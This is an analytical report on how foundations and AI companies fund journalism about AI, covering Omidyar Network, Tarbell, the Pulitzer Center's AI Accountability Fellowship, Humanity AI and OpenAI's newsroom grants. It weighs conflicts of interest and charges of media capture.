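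On November 17 Kathleen Kingsbury, who runs the Times's Opinion section, announced that Sun was joining it as a writer. Sun would write a weekly newsletter on AI and help shape editorials on technology, according to the memo reprinted in Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times announces new hires in Opinion*.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 the next day, and trading began on November 19 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). On the day Anthropic set the price, the Times published Sun's essay, which drew on a year of conversations with Anthropic employees. Sun described their beliefs about AI safety and discussed whether the company could keep to its safety mission after listing.

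The complaint came from ZeroHedge, a financial site with a long record of publishing conspiracy theories. It reported in late November that the Times had not disclosed payments to Sun from an Anthropic investor. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarized the report in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者* (2026). On November 30 the conservative site Hot Air ran its own version, *NYTimes*, in which Strom (2026) wrongly called the money "Anthropic funding". The money came from Omidyar, which owns a tiny fraction of Anthropic.

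Omidyar replied that its residents have full editorial independence. Tarbell's Cillian Crosson said Tarbell had not paid for the Times essay but had supported an August article by Sun about data centers, which carried a note disclosing this. The Times had not replied to ZeroHedge when ZeroHedge published its report, and 凤凰网's report includes no reply from Sun. Nobody has reported evidence that Omidyar or another investor interfered with the essay.

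Most of the facts do not depend on ZeroHedge. Omidyar announced the residency and the share purchase, and the Times announced the job. The $50,000 is the program's advertised rate, not a figure from Sun's contract. The claim that the disclosure was missing comes from ZeroHedge, but any Times subscriber could check it, which makes it less likely that ZeroHedge invented it.

The Times had good reason to add a one-sentence note about Omidyar's funding, because Omidyar may well have paid for part of the reporting. If the year of conversations ended in November 2026, it overlapped with the whole residency, and the essay's subject is close to the one Omidyar had agreed to support. However, the residency had ended four months earlier, and Omidyar had never hidden the payment or the shares. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, which covered Omidyar's share purchase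 in 2024, disclosed in brackets that Omidyar and another buyer, the Ford Foundation, had sponsored some of the site's projects and that Ford was one of its investors.

### How a charity comes to own part of an AI company

A foundation with an endowment invests it and spends some of the returns on grants. Fund managers usually choose which companies to invest in. Omidyar Network's stake in Anthropic was unusual because the network's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, sought out the investment.

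After OpenAI's board crisis in late 2023, Kubzansky called a contact at Anthropic and asked whether the company would like an investor who cared about its mission as well as returns. He was too late for that funding round but soon heard of another opportunity. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought a large stake in Anthropic for $500 million in 2021, then collapsed in 2022. Its administrators sold the shares in 2024 to repay customers (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*).

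Omidyar invested $1.5 million, the Ford Foundation $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Together they bought just under 250,000 shares at about $30 each. A couple of other foundations pulled out, and Kubzansky recalled them asking why a company with so much money needed theirs.

The buyers received no special rights, and Kubzansky told ImpactAlpha they were "under no illusions" about their influence. They mainly asked that workers have a say when their employers introduce AI. All three foundations recognized the risk of "impact washing", in which a company uses a charity's good name without earning it, and said they would sell if Anthropic abandoned its stated values. In its announcement, Omidyar Network (2024) praised Anthropic's transparency and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees some of the company's board seats.

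ZeroHedge valued Omidyar's shares at more than $55 million when trading opened, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Omidyar bought just under 50,000 shares, which would be worth less than $5 million at the first day's closing price of about $97, so the valuation can be right only if Anthropic had since split each share into ten or more. Some kind of split almost certainly took place, because without one the 2024 price would have implied a company worth nearly $400 billion, and investors valued Anthropic at only $61.5 billion a year later. At $55 million, the stake would be worth about 37 times what Omidyar paid and would be roughly 0.005 percent of the company.

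Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, have a far larger interest. They moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that reinvests the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Kevin Bass (2026), a critic, values the stake at more than $7.7 billion and says it is held by Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. He dates the $500 million valuation to early 2025. Anthropic's value has since risen from $61.5 billion to more than $1 trillion, so a stake worth several billion dollars is credible, but the exact figure needs a better source.

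Jaan Tallinn, another funder of AI safety work, was among Anthropic's first investors and became a billionaire through the company, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Coefficient Giving and Tallinn together supplied 97 percent of the money Manifund records for Tarbell, so nearly all of Tarbell's known funding comes from people who have invested in a company its reporters cover.

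### What the funder stands to gain

When a foundation's shares rise in price, the gain goes to future grants rather than to any individual, but its staff may still be pleased to have more to give away. A 1 percent rise in Anthropic's share price would add about $550,000 to a $55 million stake, enough for eleven residencies. By Bass's figure, the same rise would add $77 million to Moskovitz and Tuna's holding, more than three times what Coefficient Giving has given Tarbell.

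Sums this large create a real conflict of interest, but that doesn't make a funder likely to try to profit from it through journalism. A 1 percent rise would add over $10 billion to the company's value, and one essay seems unlikely to cause that, especially one that questions whether the company's mission will survive its listing.

Funders also want things that a higher share price cannot buy. Omidyar wants workers to have more power and technology markets to have more competition, while Coefficient Giving wants a lower risk of catastrophe. Coverage can help with these aims and hurt the shares, or the reverse:

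| Coverage that leads to | Likely effect on Anthropic's shares | Effect on the funder's stated aims |
|---|---|---|
| A better reputation for Anthropic | Up a little | Good only if Anthropic deserves it |
| Costly safety tests for every large developer | Down, unless rivals suffer more | Good for Coefficient Giving |
| Rules that only the richest companies can afford | Possibly up | Bad for Omidyar, which wants more competition |
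| Bargaining rights for workers before employers adopt AI | Down if customers buy less | Good for Omidyar |
| Exposure of misconduct at Anthropic | Down | Good for both, if it leads to reform |

A funder that cared only about its shares would want friendly profiles of Anthropic and rules that keep out smaller rivals. Omidyar instead asks for stories about concentrated power in the technology industry, where Anthropic is now one of the most valuable companies. Coefficient Giving's motives are harder to judge, because strict safety rules could either cost Anthropic money or protect it from less careful competitors, depending on how legislators write them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies regulating themselves. That is consistent with the foundation's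 safety aims, but a shareholder who expected regulation to help Anthropic might say the same.

### Does alarm about AI make money for Anthropic?

Some critics think the funders' financial interest and their stated aims have merged. In September 2026 Crozier described groups that warn about AI as backed by Anthropic's allies. Bass had gone further three days earlier, accusing Anthropic of building "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off". (Regulatory capture is when a company bends rules to its own advantage.)

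Bass describes a loop in which a rise in Anthropic's shares enriches Good Ventures. Good Ventures then has more money for Tarbell, whose reporters spread alarm, and for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed as an outside evaluator. The alarm makes the models seem powerful and increases demand for regulation, which benefits Anthropic and raises its shares again. Bass concludes that neither METR nor Tarbell can risk letting Anthropic fail.

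Bass is right that if a foundation holds much of its wealth in one company, its grants will tend to grow and shrink with that company, and its grantees have some reason to care how it does. But he exaggerates when he says METR is on Anthropic's payroll, since his own argument is about a foundation that owns Anthropic shares. He also exaggerates when he says Tarbell publishes articles in The Verge and Time, since those outlets' own editors decide what to print.

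The weakest part of the argument is the claim that alarm about AI leads to profit. Frightening stories may convince customers that AI is powerful and make a company with a cautious reputation look like the safest supplier. But they may also lead to expensive rules, put off customers and increase opposition to the data centers that Anthropic needs. Nobody has measured whether the benefits to the company outweigh the harms, and Bass gives no evidence that they do.

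The coverage does not fit well with the idea that donors are paying for it to lift Anthropic's shares. Reporters funded for that purpose should spare the company and avoid damaging the industry just before the listing. Tarbell fellows have criticized Anthropic, as Tani found, and *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in Tarbell's newsletter Transformer, examined the employees' giving plans. On November 9, nine days before Anthropic set its share price, Transformer's editor called for the resignation of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to 凤凰网. Huang resigned three days later, though Nvidia's board reappointed him on November 23.

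People in the effective altruism movement have criticized Anthropic too. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* accuses the company of playing down its ties to the movement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which weakens one of Omidyar's reasons for investing. No grant is known to have paid for either post, so they are evidence of opinion within the movement but not of what donors will fund.

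A milder version of the charge, that funded writers may go a little easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI without anyone asking them to, is more convincing. Only a comparison of many stories about both companies could settle whether they do.

This pressure may soon grow. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts at up to three to one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes that the value of all these gifts depends on the share price and that the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Coefficient Giving, which now invites outside donors who give more than $250,000 a year, expects to handle some of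 the new money.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* asks what will happen if an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organizations meant to oversee it. Omidyar's $1.5 million purchase hardly raises that problem, but a gift from hundreds of Anthropic employees to a newsroom program would. Many of those employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

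## The Pulitzer Center and Humanity AI: money for ethics and labor reporting

Omidyar Network also supports AI reporting through the Pulitzer Center, a Washington nonprofit that pays journalists around the world to cover subjects such as rainforests, global health and AI. The center has no part in awarding the Pulitzer Prizes. Several other foundations also fund its AI program, as does Humanity AI, an alliance of ten foundations that plans to spend $500 million. These donors mostly worry about discrimination, surveillance, corporate power and jobs. They choose subjects much as the donors behind Tarbell do, but critics of donor-funded AI journalism have given them less attention.

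### The AI Accountability Fellowship

The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Fellowship has nine journalists from five continents in its 2026-27 class, according to the center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. Each receives up to $25,000 over ten months, plus training and a mentor. They are investigating data centers, the models that governments use to make decisions, and surveillance technology. In the four earlier classes, 35 fellows reported in 29 countries, according to the center's *AI Accountability Network*. Their subjects included AI in social welfare and gig workers who unknowingly helped train systems used for repression.

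The grant pays $2,500 a month, less than a third of what Omidyar pays its residents, and several fellows already have jobs. Adam Mahoney covers climate for the US outlet Capital B News, and Collins Mtika is the founding director of an investigative journalism center in Malawi. For them, the grant funds an investigation rather than their livelihood. A reporter who can return to the same job when the grant ends has less reason to please the funder than one whose whole salary comes from an intermediary. Another fellow, Effie Webb, works for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, which has also hosted Tarbell fellows. Its editors evidently don't think either program commits them to one side of the argument about AI.

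The training covers how to audit an algorithm, such as one that selects welfare claimants for fraud checks. In a typical audit, a reporter obtains the scores the algorithm gave to thousands of people and compares how often it wrongly flagged people in different groups, such as citizens and immigrants. If nobody will release the records, the reporter can sometimes submit invented cases that differ in a single detail and see whether the result changes. Fellows also learn to find sources and documents and to use open-source intelligence, which is public evidence such as satellite images and company registers. At the end, they write up their methods for other reporters, which also lets people who are skeptical of the donors check the work.

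The center also offers courses and shorter-term reporting grants. Some of its grants pay for reporting that uses AI rather than covers it. Reporters have used machine learning to map gold mines in the Amazon and to predict which oil wells in Texas would be abandoned.

The program's named funders are the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network, Luminate, the Park Foundation and Humanity AI. They amount to fewer than six independent sources of money, because MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network all belong to Humanity AI, and the Omidyars also founded Luminate. According to the Pulitzer Center's donor list, Luminate, Omidyar Network and Park support the AI accountability work, while Ford and MacArthur pay for the courses. The center also receives grants unrelated to AI, so it would probably survive the loss of its AI grants. The Gates Foundation pays for coverage of global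 health, and Norway's aid agency pays for coverage of oceans and rainforests.

The 2026-27 fellows are the first who must also draw up and carry out an impact plan. Flora Pereira, the center's chief impact officer, said every fellow will ask "from the outset" who can use the reporting and how it can reach them. Those people may be policymakers or the communities that an AI system affects. The center also arranged workshops for the fellows and civil society groups to discuss how they could together hold AI companies accountable.

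### Two investigations and what followed

Sofia Schurig, a fellow at the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo, investigated how people use AI to make images of child sexual abuse and identified 14 Instagram profiles that shared sexualized AI images of children. According to the Pulitzer Center, Instagram's owner, Meta, confirmed that it had removed the profiles because of the report, and Brazil's consumer protection agency then began monitoring Meta and forwarded the complaint to the federal police. Google removed an app after another story in the series.

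In November 2025, the Brazilian government's lawyers announced that a foreign website selling such images had taken them down after receiving a legal notice. They said the notice was based on Núcleo's investigation, according to the Pulitzer Center (2025). Meta and the government both said they acted because of the reporting. This is much better evidence that the story had consequences than the order of events, which is often all that funders cite. The center also credits former fellows with new legislation in Brazil, but it doesn't name the law, so that claim is harder to check.

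The second investigation took 18 months and examined Match Group, which owns the dating apps Tinder and Hinge. The Dating Apps Reporting Project produced it with the Pulitzer Center and The Markup, a nonprofit technology site, and The Guardian published it in February 2025. The reporters found that Match had known about abusive users for years. In August, shareholder Ned Habedus sued the company's directors (Fortune, 2025). The complaint cited several of the project's findings, according to the Pulitzer Center (2025).

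In December, six women sued Match in Denver. Stephen Matthews, a cardiologist, had drugged and raped or sexually assaulted them, and a court had already sentenced him to at least 158 years in prison. The women allege that Match told one survivor it had permanently banned him, but that he remained on Hinge and appeared there as a "standout" match. Their 54-page complaint cites the investigation, according to the Pulitzer Center. The lawyers clearly found the reporting useful, but the women had their own evidence and might have sued without it. The case also shows how broadly the center defines AI accountability, since the main allegation is that a company failed to keep out known attackers.

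In a prominent note above the text, The Markup's *Dating App Rape Survivors File Lawsuit Accusing Hinge, Tinder of “Accommodating Rapists”* (2025) credits the Pulitzer Center's AI network as a partner. A reader who wanted to know which foundations support the network would have to visit the center's website.

### How Humanity AI spends its money

Humanity AI began on October 14, 2025, with a promise of $500 million over five years, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). Its members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. They want to shift influence over AI from the companies that develop it to ordinary people. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*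 (2025), each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the arts and humanities, work, and security. The examples of security that members gave at the launch include safe driverless cars and fair automated lending, but not preventing the loss of human control over AI, which is the main fear of Tarbell's donors.

The $500 million includes both grants that members make on their own, which they call aligned grants, and a pooled fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. The MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement describes both but doesn't give the split between them. The pool's first $18 million, announced in May 2026, is less than 4 percent of the total. So most of a member foundation's AI giving may still go out under its own name.

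Published accounts of the May grants disagree about how many organizations received them. Cummings (2026), in *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund*, counts twelve grants of $500,000 and one of $3 million, which would total $9 million, but lists only ten recipients of the smaller grants. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* is the fullest copy of Humanity AI's announcement. It lists ten grants of $500,000 and one of $3 million, a total of $8 million. The other $10 million was for a call for proposals that had not yet opened. Humanity AI gives the number of recipients as twelve, which is correct only if both partners in the $3 million project count. The Mellon Foundation (2026) and Omidyar Network (2026) posted versions that name nine and seven of the $500,000 recipients as examples.

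Some organizations received money both from the pool and directly from a member. The MacArthur Foundation has announced $10 million in aligned grants, several of them to the same recipients:

| Recipient | From the pool, May 2026 | From MacArthur directly | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Society | $3 million, with the Digital Public Library of America | $500,000 | Public discussion of AI, beginning in libraries |
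| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | $2 million | Policy research on labor, climate, government and national security |
| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | $1 million | Training and support for reporters who cover AI |
| DAIR Institute | $500,000 | None announced | Research led by affected communities |
| TechEquity | $500,000 | None announced | Holding technology companies to account for their economic effects |
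| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | None | $1 million | Measuring AI's effects on the economy and workers |

The Pulitzer Center's two grants total $1.5 million. A class of nine fellows costs at most $225,000 in stipends, so the grants could pay for six classes with money left over for staff and training.

The pool's other recipients were the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, the Council on Foreign Relations, Kinfolk Tech, the Partnership on AI and Student Defense. Not all of them oppose the industry. The Partnership on AI brings companies together with academics and campaigners, and the Council on Foreign Relations is a mainstream foreign policy institute.

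### AI Now, DAIR and the labor groups

The AI Now Institute in New York is the clearest example of how these grants affect the news without paying a reporter. The institute needs money to employ its specialists on data centers, national security and corporate power, and journalists call them for comment. In the two weeks to November 10, 2026, its *Press* page listed staff comments on a climate pledge in Politico Pro, on an OpenAI policy essay in TechCrunch, on a former senator's new job at Palantir on NPR, and on AI safety in Wired.

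The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, founded the Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute. Humanity AI's grant to DAIR is meant to connect researchers who work within affected communities, so that those communities gain "grassroots knowledge and power to shape the future of AI". DAIR therefore both produces research and tries to build the influence of the people it studies, activities that a university department would usually keep further apart.

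Labor groups had a modest part in the first round. The recipients included TechEquity, which works on the economic effects of the technology industry, and AI Now, whose grant partly covers labor, but no unions. Humanity AI (2026) gave workers a larger role in its $10 million call for proposals, which was open from September 10 to October 21. The call covered labor, education and culture. Humanity AI offered between $75,000 and $1 million for projects lasting up to three years, and said it particularly wanted projects led by workers and their organizations. Its *Open Call for Proposals* suggests, for example, a campaign for enforceable rules on AI at work and a coalition against AI surveillance of employees. But every application needed a charity as its lead organization, and most American unions have a different tax status, so they could only join applications led by a charity.

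Humanity AI also excluded projects that mainly did research, taught people to use AI, or promoted its adoption. A study of how many jobs AI had destroyed would not qualify by itself, but a campaign by people who had lost those jobs could. A labor economist who suspected that AI had so far done little damage to employment would have to seek funding elsewhere, perhaps from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which has funding from MacArthur to measure AI's effect on jobs.

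### Telling a different story about AI

These funders say openly that they want to change how people think about AI. MacArthur wants the public and policymakers to understand that Silicon Valley's vision for the technology "is not inevitable". Michele Jawando, who runs Omidyar Network, said that Humanity AI "tells a different story about artificial intelligence", one in which the goal is human flourishing. In its call for proposals, Humanity AI suggested that artists might "confront dominant narratives about AI". The European AI & Society Fund has been even more direct. Its 2026 *Call for proposals* offered €2 million under the title "Building Narrative Power", in grants of up to €150,000, for new ways of talking about data centers, jobs and young people's lives.

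The Pulitzer Center used similar language when it introduced its new fellows, accusing large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". It contrasted these narratives with journalism about AI's "real and current impact".

The statement combines several complaints, some stronger than others. AI companies give money to newsrooms, and people who sell AI obviously benefit if its spread seems unavoidable. The claim about extinction is weaker. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public warning in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, but most of the known money for journalism about that danger comes from Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn. The people behind that money have invested in Anthropic, but their stated aim is to prevent a catastrophe. Many people who fear such a catastrophe also reject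 the idea that AI's spread is unavoidable, since they want governments to slow AI down or stop parts of it.

The center also takes a side on whether extinction is a serious danger when it describes present harms as the "real" ones. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, takes the same side more explicitly. According to the institute's summary, she distinguished genuine safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in Wired. A scientist can reasonably argue that position, but when an organization that trains reporters takes it, it raises the problem that critics saw in Tarbell's early job notices, which asked for applicants worried about advanced AI. The center's courses promise to avoid "both hype and unnecessary alarmism", but a reporter who thought the alarm was justified might wonder how welcome that view would be.

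### Impact plans and the line between journalism and advocacy

The most serious objection to the Pulitzer Center's program concerns its choice of subjects and its impact plan. The center looks for ideas that "hold AI accountable", so a proposal about AI helping nurses in Malawi would presumably do badly unless it also reported a problem. Under the impact plan, fellows commit to putting their findings in front of people who might act on them. Newspapers have always boasted when a minister resigned after one of their stories, but they usually learn about such consequences after publication, whereas a fellow has to think about them before finishing the reporting.

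This could affect what a fellow finds. A fellow might audit a system for detecting welfare fraud and discover that it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced. The result would be newsworthy, but it would give campaigners and legislators little to act on. A fellow who has already planned meetings with both may be tempted to examine a different system instead. This could happen without any request from the donors, and the editor might never learn about the dropped audit.

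The donors' descriptions add to the concern. In a section headed "Building Power, Not Just Commentary", the Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* describes the recipients of the May grants, including the Pulitzer Center, as "actively shifting the balance of power". The center didn't write that description and need not act on it, but it is a fair guide to what one donor thinks it is paying for.

Pereira answers that the center wants to work with the communities that most need the findings, and that fellows should plan how to reach them. The companies that make the systems have lobbyists and press offices, but a claimant who loses benefits because of a faulty score has neither and may not read the newspaper that exposed the fault. If a fellow explains the findings at a public meeting, in the local language, the audience can decide what to do with them. The Brazilian investigation supports this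 argument, because the children in those images could not have gathered the evidence or taken it to the government. It is also an easy case, since almost nobody defends the material that the government and Meta removed. A plan to bring evidence about data centers to a town council about to vote on one would involve a political dispute.

The Pulitzer Center's *Ethics and Standards Policy* also bars donors from dictating what the center publishes, and gives the center and its partner outlets full control of the journalism. Journalists who receive grants may not contact a donor without first discussing it with senior managers, but donors may pass on information and contacts. The policy tells journalists both to "distinguish between advocacy and news reporting" and to "give voice to the voiceless", which may be hard for a fellow with an impact plan.

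These rules protect the article better than the impact plan. An editor at El Espectador in Colombia can cut or reject what a fellow writes, but the fellow owes the plan to the Pulitzer Center. The center could reduce the risk by having fellows write their plans after their editors have approved the findings, and by counting it as a success when a fellow finds that a system works well. A fellow who sends a regulator the evidence and answers questions about it is still doing something close to journalism, but one who urges the regulator to adopt a particular rule has become an advocate. Readers of that fellow's next article should know about the advocacy.

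### Whether critics apply the same standard

Tani and the Washington Examiner both investigated Tarbell because its donors hold strong views about AI and pay for reporters to cover it. The same is true of the Pulitzer Center's AI program. Ford and Omidyar both fund the program, and Ford bought shares in Anthropic alongside Omidyar. ZeroHedge attacked Omidyar over its shares, but the program's connection to Anthropic through these donors has attracted much less comment than Tarbell's links to the company.

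Some of the difference is fair. Tarbell depends on one foundation, covers only AI and pays for full-time reporters, while the Pulitzer Center has many donors and covers many subjects. But Tarbell names all its larger donors, and the Pulitzer Center lets donors remain anonymous, although it says it refuses gifts that could create even the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Others can check reporting on present harms in a way they can't check warnings of a future catastrophe. Brazilian officials, for example, could visit the website that Núcleo had exposed. Critics could also argue that such reporting deserves more trust for this reason. Being easy to check is a good reason to believe a particular article, but it doesn't answer the complaint about how donors influence the choice of articles. Much of what Tarbell's fellows write, such as the NBC report on OpenAI's legal threats, is also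 just as easy to check.

The double standard is most obvious in the impact plan. If Coefficient Giving had funded a program that required Tarbell's fellows to plan how to get their AI risk stories to senators, the Washington Examiner would probably have led with it, and the Pulitzer Center might well have cited it as another case of media capture.

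## AI companies' grants to newsrooms and payments to online creators

Technology companies' grants to newsrooms rarely pay for reporting on AI. Most of the money from OpenAI and Microsoft helps newsrooms use AI, by covering engineers, training and software. The Pulitzer Center accuses technology companies of capturing the media through grants, but because these grants don't buy stories, any influence on coverage would have to be indirect. A newsroom could come to depend on a company's support, and its staff could grow used to the product or friendly with the people who supply it. By contrast, some AI safety groups and industry allies pay online creators to deliver a message, and viewers often can't tell that the creators were paid.

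### What the companies give

OpenAI's main American programs run through two intermediaries. The American Journalism Project (AJP) raises money for more than 50 nonprofit local newsrooms. The Lenfest Institute, which owns The Philadelphia Inquirer, supports local news around the country. OpenAI's *Partnership with American Journalism Project to support local news* announced the company's first gift to AJP. OpenAI (2024) announced the start of the Lenfest program, with Microsoft as an equal partner. The company renewed its support for both in 2026.

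| Program | Date | Cash | Product credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJP | July 2023 | $5 million from OpenAI | Up to $5 million from OpenAI |
| Lenfest | October 2024 | $2.5 million each from OpenAI and Microsoft | $2.5 million each from OpenAI and Microsoft |
| AJP | July 2026 | $5 million from OpenAI | $3 million from OpenAI |
| Lenfest | September 2026 | $5 million from OpenAI | $5 million from OpenAI |

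OpenAI has promised the two programs $17.5 million in cash and up to $15.5 million in credits. Microsoft did not join the latest round and has not decided whether to continue after its current funding ends in 2027, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026).

Each of the first five Lenfest newsrooms received $500,000 to hire an AI engineer for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*. Eleven organizations have taken part, including The Boston Globe's parent company and ProPublica. The Lenfest Institute's *Lenfest AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program* describes their projects as mainly about sustaining the business. The Seattle Times proposed using AI to help sell advertising. The Inquirer's engineer built Dewey, a chatbot that searches the paper's archives back to the 1970s, and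 engineers in Baltimore and Chicago later adapted it for their own newsrooms.

The American Journalism Project (AJP) had passed OpenAI's money on to 31 newsrooms by the time of the renewal. One of them, Puerto Rico's Centro de Periodismo Investigativo, developed a method for translating articles with a language model and a human reviewer. Boyle Heights Beat in Los Angeles later used the method to publish urgent information during the city's fires, according to AJP's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026). Four other newsrooms used AI in their year-end appeals and saw donations rise by 30 percent. AJP doesn't compare them with similar newsrooms that didn't use AI, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to the rise.

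Outside the United States, OpenAI supports a training program run by WAN-IFRA, a global association of news publishers, that has served more than 165 newsrooms. The newsrooms receive technical help and credits. OpenAI (2026) says it is also giving more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions to students and staff at two American journalism schools, and describes this as moving its work "further upstream", to people who have not yet entered a newsroom.

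Google was making grants like these long before ChatGPT existed. The Google News Initiative and Facebook's equivalent each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years, according to CJR's *AI, the media, and the lessons of the past* (2023). Both offered training in new technology along with the money. Facebook's parent, Meta, had wound down most of its funding by mid-2023. (Tofel's finding that OpenAI has given many times as much as Google concerns cash for American newsrooms in the last few years.)

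In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to fund new newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville for Axios, a news company with a national site and a chain of local newsletters. This was the first time OpenAI had funded newsrooms directly, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). If OpenAI withdrew its funding, Axios would have to find another way to pay for these newsrooms, whereas a newspaper supported through Lenfest might lose an engineer.

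### Why credits differ from cash

AI companies charge software developers by use, so a newsroom pays a small amount each time its program sends a document or photograph to a model. Credits are vouchers that cover these charges until the credits run out. The Inquirer recently used a model to process more than 270,000 images from its archives at about 5 cents each, or about $13,500 in total. Matt Boggie, the paper's technology chief, said he would "much rather do that under these credits than on my own dime".

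A newsroom can spend OpenAI's credits only on OpenAI's services, whereas it could use cash to pay a court reporter or a lawyer, or to buy a rival's software. If the newsroom already planned to buy OpenAI's services, the credits are worth as much as cash because they free the same sum for something else. Otherwise, they are worth less to the newsroom than their face value. They also cost OpenAI less than their face value as long as it charges more than it spends on running the model, and almost nothing if the newsroom never uses them. OpenAI's second gift to Lenfest, which counts $5 million in credits toward a $10 million total, is therefore smaller than $10 million in cash would have been.

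Credits may also turn newsrooms into paying customers. An engineer who builds an archive tool adjusts its instructions to one model, tests it on that model and teaches colleagues what to expect from it. When the credits end, the newsroom must either start paying or redo some of this work with another supplier. Sharing the code, as the Inquirer did with Dewey, makes it easier for other newsrooms to build on the work, and Werdmuller recalls that ProPublica did not have to use any particular vendor. But a product that is free during the trial has an advantage over one that a newsroom has to pay for.

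The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, doesn't require grant recipients to become the company's customers. In October 2026 it gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, including AJP and some local newsrooms, and let them choose any AI tool or none, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Recipients may still feel grateful to a donor with OpenAI's name.

### The terms, and the lawsuits in the background

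Unlike OpenAI's licensing deals, the Lenfest program's grants give the company no direct access to newspapers' archives, Nieman Lab reported. Lenfest led the choice of projects, with help from a consulting firm and from Nota, a company that sells AI tools to journalists. Newsrooms must share what they learn, including technical details that would help others copy their work. Lenfest refuses to fund any newsroom that plans to use AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing.

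In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI did not explicitly promise to stay out of editorial decisions. A project to improve advertising sales hardly needs such a promise, but it would matter if a recipient were investigating OpenAI. In a note at the end of *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, Axios discloses OpenAI's funding and licensing agreement and adds that Axios "has editorial independence".

When the Lenfest program began, The New York Times and other publishers were already suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The plaintiffs against OpenAI include eight newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital. OpenAI was thus paying for engineers at some newspapers while others accused it of using their work without permission to build its products. A publisher with an OpenAI-funded engineer on staff might hesitate to sue.

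Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, speaks for the company about both its grants and its licensing deals. He told Axios that OpenAI's work with local news serves its mission and is not a commercial necessity. Tofel, by contrast, thinks the giving is marketing. OpenAI did expect to learn from the newsrooms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that working with AJP would create "a valuable feedback loop".

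### The charge of media capture

Critics use "media capture" to mean that the people journalists should be investigating have enough influence over them to soften their coverage. In its *Media Capture Report* (2026), the American advocacy group MediaJustice makes this charge against Google, Meta and the AI companies. It argues that newsrooms dependent on grants from technology companies are less likely to investigate those companies. It compares the grants to cigarette advertising in the 1960s, when newspapers were slow to report the dangers of smoking because tobacco companies were their biggest advertisers. It says the pressure is worst at outlets serving communities of color, which have thinner margins and fewer other sources of income.

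The director of Columbia University's Tow Center, which studies digital journalism, accuses OpenAI, Perplexity and Palantir of embedding their products "in the heart of newsrooms" and shaping journalism to suit their own objectives (CJR, 2026). According to an article published by the Pulitzer Center, technology companies often concentrated their grants and training in the regions where they faced the most pressure from regulators. If so, the companies were giving at least partly to gain support in those regions.

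OpenAI was under similar pressure in 2023. Altman had recently testified before Congress, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether the company had put people's data at risk. Writing in CJR that July, Mathew Ingram compared the first AJP grant to the earlier money from Google and Facebook and warned that OpenAI could stop the funding once newsrooms had served its purpose. AJP's chief executive, Sarabeth Berman, agreed that this was "totally a possibility" but thought OpenAI was behaving differently from Google and Facebook. OpenAI renewed the grant three years later, so Ingram's fear has not come true for AJP. Microsoft's hesitation, however, shows how easily a company can reconsider.

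The comparison with tobacco fits small newsrooms better than large ones. Losing a major advertiser could threaten a newspaper's survival, but $500,000 over two years is a small part of The Boston Globe's costs. *Media Capture Watch*, a project that tracks technology companies' deals with news organizations, counts 65 deals since 2018, worth more than $1 billion in total. That total includes licensing deals as well as gifts, so it doesn't measure generosity or dependence.

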